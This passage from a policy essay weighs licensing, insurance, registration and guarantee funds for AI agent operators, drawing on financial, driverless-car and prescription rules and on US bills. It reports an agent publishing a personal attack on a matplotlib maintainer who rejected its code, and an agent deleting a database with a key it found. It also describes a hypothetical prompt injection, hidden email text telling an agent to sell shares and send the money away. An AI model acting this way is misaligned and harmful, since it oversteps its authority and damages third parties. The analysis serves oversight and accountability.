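| A fault in a widely used model | Not with high limits | Nobody knows how likely it is, and it could affect most customers at once |

A spending limit also reduces accumulation risk. Suppose a retailer's agent can pay out up to £5,000 a day in refunds, and an employee checks the refunds against the orders every week. The retailer can lose at most £35,000 before somebody notices. If the same fault struck 1,000 such retailers, they could lose up to £35 million, which an insurer could plan for without knowing exactly how likely the fault was.

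The contractor is a harder case, and more important for a mandate, because its clients could lose far more than it can pay. A fault shared by 1,000 contractors, each with £250,000 of cover, could cost insurers at most £250 million. If a law required 100,000 contractors to carry the same cover, such a fault could cost insurers up to £25 billion, enough to strain the private market. A legislature could limit that total by first requiring cover only from the contractors whose agents can do the most damage. It would still have to decide in advance whether insurers could exclude shared faults and, if so, who would pay the victims.

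## Rules by activity instead of a general rule

Insurers can most easily price coverage for agents with one narrow job, which suggests regulating the job instead of the agent. Nobody would need a license just to run an agent, but a firm would need permission and insurance to move other people's money, prescribe drugs or carry passengers, whether it used an AI agent, ordinary software or employees.

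If the same rules applied to an activity whether a person or software performed it, legislators would not have to define an AI agent, and a firm could not avoid the rules by calling its software something else. Authorities that already understand payments or prescriptions could check compliance. A firm would also have no reason to choose an employee over a safer agent, or an agent over a safer employee, just to avoid a license.

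### When a financial agent needs permission

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out what the UK regulator expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, the regulator is mainly concerned with agents that go beyond giving information to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Activities that may need authorization include payment services, credit broking, financial advice and financial promotions.

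If an app that only explains how savings accounts work starts moving customers' money to better accounts, the company may need authorization that it did not need before. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) notes that companies may have to reassess their position as they add functions. A company cannot exempt itself by calling itself a technology provider, because Parliament decides which activities need permission.

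A bank remains responsible for its agent even if another company built it, and the bank's senior managers answer for the models in their areas. The FCA expects firms to understand how much autonomy an agent has, what risks it creates and which controls would work in real time and under stress. Banks must also decide whether to accept payments ordered by a customer's agent, and what they would owe if an order was wrong. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, counts consent and liability for mistaken payments among the biggest unsettled issues, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

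Some financial activities already require both authorization and insurance. Since 2018, UK companies that start payments from customers' bank accounts have had to hold professional indemnity insurance or a comparable guarantee. The amount depends partly on the value of the payments. Under these existing rules, a company whose AI agent pays bills this way would probably need both the authorization and the insurance.

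The kettle retailer probably would not, because its refund agent pays the shop's own customers from the shop's own account. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home and lets it trade with her own savings is not providing a financial service to anyone either. The FCA's approach therefore covers companies that sell financial agents much better than it covers everyone who operates an agent with access to money.

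The FCA does not plan extra regulations for AI. But Sheldon Mills, who led its review of AI in retail finance, has asked the government to examine whether general models such as ChatGPT and Claude should come under financial rules, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance*. The law firm Freshfields (2026) quotes the review's view that AI matters more once it "moves from supporting action to taking action".

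### Driverless cars in California

California has the most developed system of permits and insurance for autonomous machines, and the permit is held by the manufacturer rather than the passenger. A manufacturer must first test its vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to offer them commercially, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Each stage of testing takes at least 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its vehicles and operations are safe.

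The permit covers only particular roads and conditions. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the rules, requires manufacturers to certify that their vehicles cannot drive themselves outside those limits. A car manufacturer that wants to change the limits must update its safety case and test for at least another 25,000 miles.

Manufacturers must also show that they can pay court judgments, using insurance, a surety bond or their own assets. The California Code of Regulations' *Surety Bond* sets the bond at $5 million. According to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026), 38 American states have rules on liability cover for autonomous vehicles, with minimums ranging from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California. California's minimum does not rise with fleet size, so it protects the public much less against a company with 1,000 cars than against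 one with ten.

The required testing can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, so an equally safe car would have about a 90% chance of completing 50,000 test miles without one. A car three times as dangerous would still have a 74% chance. But in a fleet that drove a million miles a week, the difference would be clear within about a month, since the safer cars would have about eight crashes in four weeks and the others about 24. The reports that manufacturers must send after they get a permit are therefore better evidence of safety than the test miles.

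In October 2023, California suspended the permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. Another driver had knocked her into the car's path. The state also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information.

The next major case involved Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the construction incidents caused no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*,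 2026).

Liability law could have done little here, because nobody had a loss to claim for. The permit let the state act within six days and ban only the freeway trips, while the taxis kept serving city streets. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets too. Safety problems had now halted the company's freeway service in California twice in 2026, and earlier corrective measures had not kept its cars out of construction zones. So the permit system is good at stopping a known problem but less reliable at preventing it from returning.

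### British operators, sidewalk robots and an AI prescriber

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides the responsibilities that California gives to the manufacturer between two roles. One company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If nobody on board could take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems such as a breakdown. Both must be reputable, financially sound and competent, and one company may fill both roles.

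This British law is probably the closest existing law to a license for operators of AI agents, because it licenses the firm that runs the system separately from the firm that vouches for it. A similar law for refund agents would make the software vendor responsible for the model's behavior and the retailer responsible for supervising it. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so the operator license hasn't been tested in practice yet.

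A separate 2018 law covers insurance. If an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the vehicle's insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was to blame. An insurer may refuse the policyholder's own claim if the accident happened because he failed to install an update that he knew was critical to safety, but it must still pay other victims.

American states regulate delivery robots much more lightly. Florida's 2017 law let companies run small robots on sidewalks at up to 10 miles an hour without registering them as vehicles. Each robot needed brakes and a marker with its owner's name and contact details, and the company had to carry $100,000 of liability insurance for all its robots together. That could be too little for one serious injury, but a small, slow robot is much less likely than a car to cause one.

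Utah has gone further with medicine, announcing a pilot in January 2026 in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. It covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI, and doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system works alone. The doctors would almost certainly see at least one error among those 250 if the AI wrongly renewed 2% of prescriptions, but they would have only about a 22% chance of seeing one if it wrongly renewed one in 1,000.

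| System | Who needs permission | Main conditions | Cover | Restrictions so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California driverless cars | Manufacturer | Staged testing, a safety case and limits on where the cars drive | $5 million | Cruise suspended in 2023; Waymo barred from freeways in 2026 |
| UK driverless vehicles | The company that vouches for the vehicle, and the operator if nobody on board can take over | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers | Motor insurance, unlimited for injuries | None under the operator license, which is not yet in force |
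| Florida delivery robots (2017 law) | Nobody | Brakes, a speed limit and the owner's contact details | $100,000 | No state permit to suspend |
| Utah prescription renewals | Doctronic, by agreement with the state | Listed drugs only, with doctors checking the first 250 in each class | Malpractice insurance | The pilot is itself a limited permission |

### Why these rules are workable

All four systems do a defined job. A Doctronic renewal continues a prescription the patient already has, so a doctor can say in advance which drugs are safe to include. A car's manufacturer has specified where it is designed to drive, so California can ask whether it belongs on a freeway.

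Authorities can also count how much each system does, in units such as miles or prescriptions. Regulators can then compare a small company with a large one, and insurers can charge by use. PYMNTS reports that the insurer Lemonade charges Tesla drivers about 50% less per mile when the car's driver-assistance software is on. A count of an agent's tasks is less informative if one task is reading an email and the next is deleting a database.

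People already drive and renew prescriptions, so authorities can compare an AI system's performance with theirs. If human drivers have eight crashes over a given distance and driverless cars have four, the cars are probably an improvement even though they still crash. Without that comparison, a regulator may require a system to be perfect or accept one that is worse than the people it replaces.

It also helps that an authority was already responsible for driving and that outsiders can see what happens on a road, whereas police cannot watch an AI agent change a client's records. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that since July, police who see a driverless car break a traffic rule have been able to send its manufacturer a notice, which the manufacturer must answer within 72 hours.

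Some software agents meet these conditions fairly well. A retailer can count refunds, compare its agent's mistakes with its employees', and report both to the authority that enforces consumer law. A contractor's agent that maintains clients' databases is harder to regulate this way because its jobs vary, no authority licenses the work, and the number of completed jobs is a poor measure of the chance that it will destroy a client's records.

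### One afternoon with a general-purpose agent

Suppose a woman in England gives a personal agent access to her email, her payment card and her share-trading account. In one afternoon, it books a flight and hotel for £900, writes to her former landlord demanding the return of a £1,400 deposit, and sells £5,000 of shares to buy others.

| Job | Permission the agent's provider may need | Compulsory cover | A mistake the rules could miss |
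|---|---|---|---|
| Book the trip | A travel license, if the provider sells the flight and hotel as a package | Protection if the travel company fails | Booking the wrong month |
| Write the letter | None | None | A false accusation against the landlord |
| Trade the shares | FCA authorization, if the provider manages or arranges investments as a business | Depends on the service | A bad trade by an agent she runs on her own computer |

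Compulsory protection may not cover the mistake an AI agent is likely to make. The travel rules, for example, protect customers whose travel company goes bankrupt. They don't help a customer whose agent books a ticket for May instead of March, because the company is still in business and the ticket is valid.

The rules on legal letters leave a different kind of gap. In England, anyone may write one for somebody else, but a solicitor who does so must carry at least £2 million of professional insurance. The landlord could suffer the same harm whoever wrote the letter. If the agent then started a court claim for her, its provider might need authorization, because conducting litigation for other people is a restricted activity.

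A narrower AI legal service can fit into the existing system. In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorized Garfield, an AI-driven law firm that helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The client approves each step, named solicitors remain accountable, and the firm carries the usual insurance. Garfield could get a license for legal work because it does nothing else.

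With a general-purpose agent, a failure in one job can cause a loss in another. Suppose a hotel's email contains hidden text telling the agent to sell the woman's shares and send the money to a stranger. If the agent obeys, a failure in booking travel causes a financial loss. The FCA might then examine the trade, the Information Commission the use of her data, and the CMA the provider's terms, without any of them having approved the agent as a whole.

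The four regulators in the DRCF have promised to cooperate, which should help where their responsibilities overlap but cannot give them powers that none of them has. Loosemore points out that people who use public services are not these regulators' main concern, and wants the government to set its own rules for agents in those services. If the woman's agent also applied for a benefit and gave the wrong income, the mistake could have serious consequences without involving any of the permissions in the table.

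One solution is to give the general-purpose agent separate permissions for each activity, so that it behaves like several narrow agents. While booking travel, it could use a card with a £1,000 limit and have no access to her shares. The hidden text could then cost her at most £1,000. California similarly requires that a self-driving car be unable to drive itself outside its approved area. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Mills review calls for customers to be able to give agents "bounded, revocable, verifiable authority", which separate permissions would provide.

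However, the woman would lose some convenience. A general-purpose agent is appealing partly because it can work out that she needs £900 for the trip and sell just enough shares to pay for it. With separate permissions, she would have to approve the transfer herself. One extra approval seems reasonable, given how much more she could lose from her share account than from her card.

### A general rule based on what an agent could do

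A general rule could fill the gaps by depending on the agent's permissions, whatever job it does. Suppose a law required insurance from any business whose agent could do one of the following without human approval:

- move more than £10,000 a day of other people's money
- change or delete other people's business records
- take any other action that would cost outsiders more than £50,000 to reverse

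An inspector could check these permissions more easily than a model's level of agency. The table applies both approaches to several agents.

| Agent | Would activity rules apply? | Would the general rule apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer's refund agent, capped at £5,000 a day | Not beyond ordinary consumer law | No |
| Contractor's agent that can delete a client's records | Probably not | Yes |
| Bank's agent that makes customers' payments | Yes | Yes |
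| Agent a person runs at home to trade her own shares | Probably not | No |
| Agent that published an attack on a software maintainer | No | Probably not |

The contractor is the main reason to consider a general rule. It has £2,000 in the bank and its agent could do £200,000 of damage, yet database maintenance is not a licensed activity. A law that regulated only finance, medicine and driving would not cover one of the strongest cases for compulsory insurance.

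Neither approach would help the maintainer much. People in a free country don't need a license to publish a blog post, and it would be hard to prove in advance that an agent's writing could cause £50,000 of harm. A legislature could lower the threshold or count damage to reputation, but the rule might then cover every agent that can send an email.

Spending power is the easiest of the three triggers to enforce, because a payment company can see and cap it. An operator could divide £30,000 a day among four accounts to stay under the limit, so the law would have to apply the limit to their combined total. The limit should also apply to the most the agent can pay, not what it usually pays, because an agent that normally sends £200 a day but could send £50,000 is still dangerous if something goes wrong.

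Access is harder to judge. A rule based only on the access an operator intended to give would not have covered the key that PocketOS's agent used. Inspectors would have to search for keys the agent could find, which would take more work than reading a list of permissions.

A bank that needed FCA authorization could also have to pay for a second set of checks under the general rule. The law could exempt firms that already have permission for the activity, if their existing insurance covers the agent's mistakes. The exemption should cover only that activity, because a payment company's license doesn't show that its agent can safely maintain another company's medical records.

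Whether an action is reversible can depend more on the surrounding system than on the agent. The PocketOS deletion would have done much less harm if the host's 48-hour delay had already applied to it. Under the general rule, a contractor could avoid the insurance requirement by giving its agent access only to systems that delay deletions and keep a tested backup the agent can't reach. That would be legitimate, since the client would get its records back without making a claim.

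## Finding operators and covering the uninsured

Licensing and compulsory insurance work best on operators who intend to obey the law. The operators most likely to leave victims unpaid may not intend to. They include people who run agents anonymously, people who run downloaded models on their own computers, and firms in other countries. A large retailer would probably comply, but it could usually pay its victims even without insurance.

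### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes the change as a minor speed improvement. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, recognized the account as an AI agent and rejected its code. The agent then researched him and published a 1,100-word post attacking him by name.

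Nobody knew who was running the agent. Shambaugh appealed for the operator to come forward, and he describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, The Shamblog. GitHub's public data showed the agent working day and night for 59 hours. It published the attack eight hours into that stretch, which Shambaugh treats as good evidence that it was acting on its own.

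The operator came forward about six days after the attack but stayed anonymous. The operator had set up the agent, an OpenClaw program with its own accounts, as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no one company could see everything the agent did. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually told it to reply without asking. After the attack drew complaints, the operator told it only to "act more professional" and left it running.

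Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* (2026), the operator later deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, which makes the operator's story hard to check.

An operator who wanted to stay anonymous would probably not have applied for a license. A license requirement would therefore have helped mainly if GitHub or the model companies had refused to serve unlicensed agents. An authority could then have stopped the agent within hours of a complaint. Since the operator used models from several companies, all of them would have had to check the same list.

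Even if the operator had carried insurance that covered defamation, Shambaugh would have needed to know which insurer to contact. A car's license plate can lead an injured pedestrian to the insurer even if the driver never stops, but agents have no equivalent. Liability policies also usually exclude harm the policyholder intended, so the insurer might have refused to pay if the operator had ordered the attack.

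Knowing who is responsible can help even when no one pays compensation. The news site Ars Technica covered the case using quotes that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. Because readers knew whom to blame, the site admitted the error and its reporter apologized.

### How to connect an agent to its operator

Registration gives an authority the operator's name, but a victim also needs a way to match the agent to its entry. The simplest way is an identifier, such as a number that the agent shows to every website it uses. A dishonest operator could copy someone else's number, so a safer system would use signed credentials.

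Suppose a registrar checks a contractor's identity and gives its agent a digital certificate with the number 4821. The certificate lists what the agent may do and when its permission expires. A client's computer system could then check the agent in four steps:

1. It confirms the registrar's digital signature, which shows that the certificate is genuine and that nobody has altered it.
2. It sends the agent a random number, which the agent signs with a secret key. Somebody who had only copied the certificate could not do this.
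3. It asks the registrar whether the certificate is still valid.
4. It compares the action the agent wants to take with the permissions in the certificate.

The client's system could do all this in about a second without learning the contractor's name. The check would fail if someone stole the secret key, and the name on file would be useless if the contractor had registered with false documents.

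Shambaugh improvised a simpler test. He asked anyone claiming to run the agent to send him a unique code and post the same code from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove that the person controlled the account, but not who the person was.

Investigators also need activity records to show which agent did what. To make tampering obvious, each entry could include a short code calculated from the previous entry, and the operator could send the latest code to its insurer every hour. If the operator later changed or deleted an old entry, the codes would no longer match, but the missing records could not be recovered from them.

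*Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) warns that reliable records of why an agent acted do not yet exist, and that when several agents interact, investigators may be unable to tell which one caused the harm. This is a bigger problem for deciding who was at fault than for finding the operator. If the records show that agent 4821 deleted the database, the client can find the contractor even if nobody can explain why the agent did it.

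### Two bills in Congress

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act and a House bill from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would each create part of such a system. Warner released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July.

| | Warner's discussion draft | Warner's bill as introduced | Gottheimer-Lawler bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must register | Companies that provide agents, and people who run their own | Agent providers | Nobody |
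| Role of government | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) runs the register and can remove violators | The same | The standards agency NIST writes standards |
| Outside vetting | Approved certifiers may assess agents | The same | Not a central part of the bill |
| Link to a person | Requests must be "verifiable", but no clause expressly requires the operator's name | NIST supports standards for verifying an agent's identity and registration | Standards for verifying who built and operates each agent |
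| Who bears losses | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

Senator Mark Warner's discussion draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, would require platforms with more than 50 million American customers to provide an access point for outside agents. An agent's provider would have to register before the agent could use it. Someone who ran OpenClaw only for herself would count as a provider, so she would have to register too.

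The FTC could let providers register by vouching for themselves. The FTC or a certifier it had approved would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. A certified agent would be presumed to have met its duties unless an opponent rebutted this with evidence. The FTC could not approve a certifier that got most of its revenue from a single agent provider or platform. This would reduce the conflict of interest that Weil objects to, but a certifier with ten equally important clients would still want repeat business from each of them.

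Warner's draft bill does not expressly require providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity, although CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reported that it would. The FTC would have to ensure that each request on a user's behalf was verifiable, and it would decide in later rules whether anyone had to prove a legal name.

The draft's rule on records also has a gap. Agents would have to record their actions as they happened, but users could tell them to delete those records. Someone who runs their own agent is both its user and its operator, so the matplotlib operator could have erased the agent's records without breaking this rule.

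The U.S. Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* names only Warner on the introduced version, which is before the Senate Commerce Committee. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and visit a platform as if they were the user. Such an agent would not need the special entrance, so its operator might avoid registration.

The Gottheimer-Lawler bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would help organizations find agents on their own networks. According to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the bill's standards would cover how to list every agent, verify who built and operates it without relying on a vendor's word, and cut off its access. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reports that NIST would have a year to write the standards.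 They would be voluntary for most organizations, but the bill would push federal contractors to meet them. The bill's supporters include GoDaddy and Infoblox, which sell internet naming services and could benefit if the standards use that technology.

A client that followed these standards would know which contractor's agent was in its database and could block the agent. The standards would have helped Shambaugh less, because the agent that attacked him was not on his network, so GitHub would have had to adopt them.

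### Who could check a license or policy

Neither bill would make operators carry insurance. If a legislature required a license or insurance, companies that agents depend on could check for it before an agent acted.

| Who checks | Which operators it could reach | Main cost | How operators could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model providers | Everyone who rents a model | Identity checks on millions of harmless customers | Run a downloaded model, or use someone else's account |
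| Cloud hosts | Those who run agents on rented computers, even with downloaded models | Hosts cannot easily tell agents from other software | Use a home computer or a foreign host |
| Banks and payment companies | Those whose agents spend money | Delayed or wrongly refused payments | Use an ordinary account and hide the agent's role |
| App stores | Those who install agents as apps | Reviews of every app and update | Get the program somewhere else |
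| Websites and other online services | Anyone whose agent visits, including from abroad | Some human visitors would have to prove that they are human | Make the agent look like a person, or choose a site that does not check |

Banks are well placed to check because they already verify customers' identities. They could also refuse payments from an agent that runs on a downloaded model or belongs to a foreign firm, if the money passes through them. But a bank cannot stop an agent from deleting a database or publishing an attack.

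Cloud hosts could identify some users of downloaded models, but not those who run them at home. App stores are better at checking the company that sells an agent than the person who uses it. Checking the company would still be useful if its insurance covered all its customers.

Websites could reach the widest range of operators, but they would misidentify many visitors. Suppose a site has a million visitors, including 10,000 agents, and its software detects 90% of the agents but wrongly flags 1% of the people. It would flag 9,000 agents and 9,900 people, so most of the flagged visitors would be human. That error rate might be acceptable for a check before a large payment, but not for one before reading a news article.

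Clients can check a contractor's license or insurance policy before handing over the passwords to their databases. They can do the same with a foreign contractor, although they would need to know whether a foreign license or policy was any good.

No check on this list would reliably stop a person who runs a downloaded model at home and uses it on sites that make no checks. Shambaugh raised a similar problem with AI companies' safeguards, which do not restrain open models running on people's computers. He wants rules that would make operators traceable, and he wants platforms to be required to enforce those rules.

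### Privacy and anonymous speech

Linking every agent to a legal name could also reveal what its owner reads, buys and writes. An agent might look up an illness for its owner or help a whistleblower publish a complaint. In 1995, the US Supreme Court struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, so a law against anonymous posts by agents would probably face a constitutional challenge. Goodman notes that Warner's bill avoids the most serious free-speech objections by covering only commerce. That limit also makes the bill poorly suited to dealing with an agent that publishes personal attacks.

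A registrar could protect privacy by keeping the operator's name secret and showing websites only a number. Using a different number for each site would stop companies from combining their records to track the agent. A court could order the registrar to release the name if a victim presented evidence of a genuine legal claim. This would have given Shambaugh a way to find the operator, though a court case might have cost him more than he could recover.

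Goodman questions whether the FTC is independent enough to keep a register of operators' names, because the Supreme Court has upheld the president's power to fire commissioners of independent agencies. If the law required insurance, insurers could keep the names instead, since they already need to know their customers. An agent could show a policy number, and a victim could send a claim to the insurer without knowing who the operator was. This would spread the information among several companies, but each would still have a list that hackers might steal.

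### How motor insurance deals with evasion

Many drivers evade compulsory insurance even though their cars have license plates and police can stop them. The Insurance Research Council, an American industry body, estimated that about 15% of US drivers were uninsured in 2023. It calculates the rate by comparing injury claims against uninsured drivers with those against insured drivers. Operators of AI agents could probably evade an insurance mandate more easily than drivers do, at least until agents had identifiers comparable to license plates.

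Many American drivers have uninsured-motorist cover, which some states require. If an uninsured driver injures them, their own insurer pays, up to the policy's limit. A business that insures its own records against a contractor's mistakes has similar protection.

In the UK, a guarantee fund called the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people injured by uninsured drivers, generally paying what a court would have awarded. The Bureau can try to recover the money from the driver. Every company that sells compulsory motor insurance must join the Bureau and pay a levy, which it passes on to its customers, so insured drivers end up paying for the harm that uninsured drivers cause.

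The Bureau also compensates people injured by drivers nobody can trace. But if nobody can identify the vehicle, it generally pays for property damage only when the accident also caused a significant injury. This rule is meant to stop a driver who backed into a wall from blaming a stranger who drove away. Many American uninsured-motorist policies guard against similar false claims by requiring physical contact with the missing car or an independent witness.

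### A guarantee fund for agents

If a similar fund covered agents, the cost to insured operators would depend heavily on how many others evaded the law.

Suppose 100,000 operators must have insurance, and each causes an average of £1,500 of harm a year. The fund pays for all the harm that uninsured operators cause, and insured operators share the cost equally.

| Operators without insurance | Harm the fund pays for each year | Levy on each insured operator |
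|---|---|---|
| 15% | £22.5 million | £265 |
| 50% | £75 million | £1,500 |
| 80% | £120 million | £6,000 |

The levy would be tolerable if evasion were as common as it is among American drivers. If half the operators evaded the law, the levy would double the cost of being insured, and more operators might drop their coverage. The actual levy could be even higher, because operators who avoid insurance may also be more careless.

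Fines would not deter many uninsured operators. If a policy cost £1,500 a year and the authorities caught one evader in 20, a fine would have to exceed £30,000 to make evasion cost more than insurance on average. A business with £2,000 in the bank could not pay that fine or fully compensate its victims. Cutting off its access to clients and payment services would be a stronger deterrent.

A legislature could instead finance the fund with a small charge on rented models. Uninsured operators who rented a model would then contribute automatically, and so would the developers if they could not pass on the whole charge. People who used downloaded models would still pay nothing.

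The fund would work best when the victim knows who the operator is. The victim could prove the claim against the operator in the usual way, and the fund would pay what the operator could not.

If the operator is unknown, the victim might struggle to prove that an agent was involved. When a database goes missing, a contractor's agent, a hacker or a careless employee could be responsible. Shambaugh had 59 hours of public activity data and a statement from the operator, which is more evidence than most victims would have, but he still could not rule out a human author.

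The Bureau's rule on property would not work for agents, because they mostly cause financial losses, not injuries. A fund for agents could instead require a record from an independent party, such as the cloud host or the bank, showing that an agent took the harmful action. It could also pay only part of each loss, so that a business would gain less by blaming an invented agent for its own mistake.

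The fund would also need a rule about crime. If it paid whenever an unknown person's agent stole money or data, operators who had obeyed the law could end up insuring the country against much of its cybercrime. A legislature could start by covering harm caused by the agents of known operators who had no insurance, and later add a small, capped scheme for untraceable agents. That scheme might pay to restore records or get a false post removed, which would have helped Shambaugh more than the right to sue someone he could not name.
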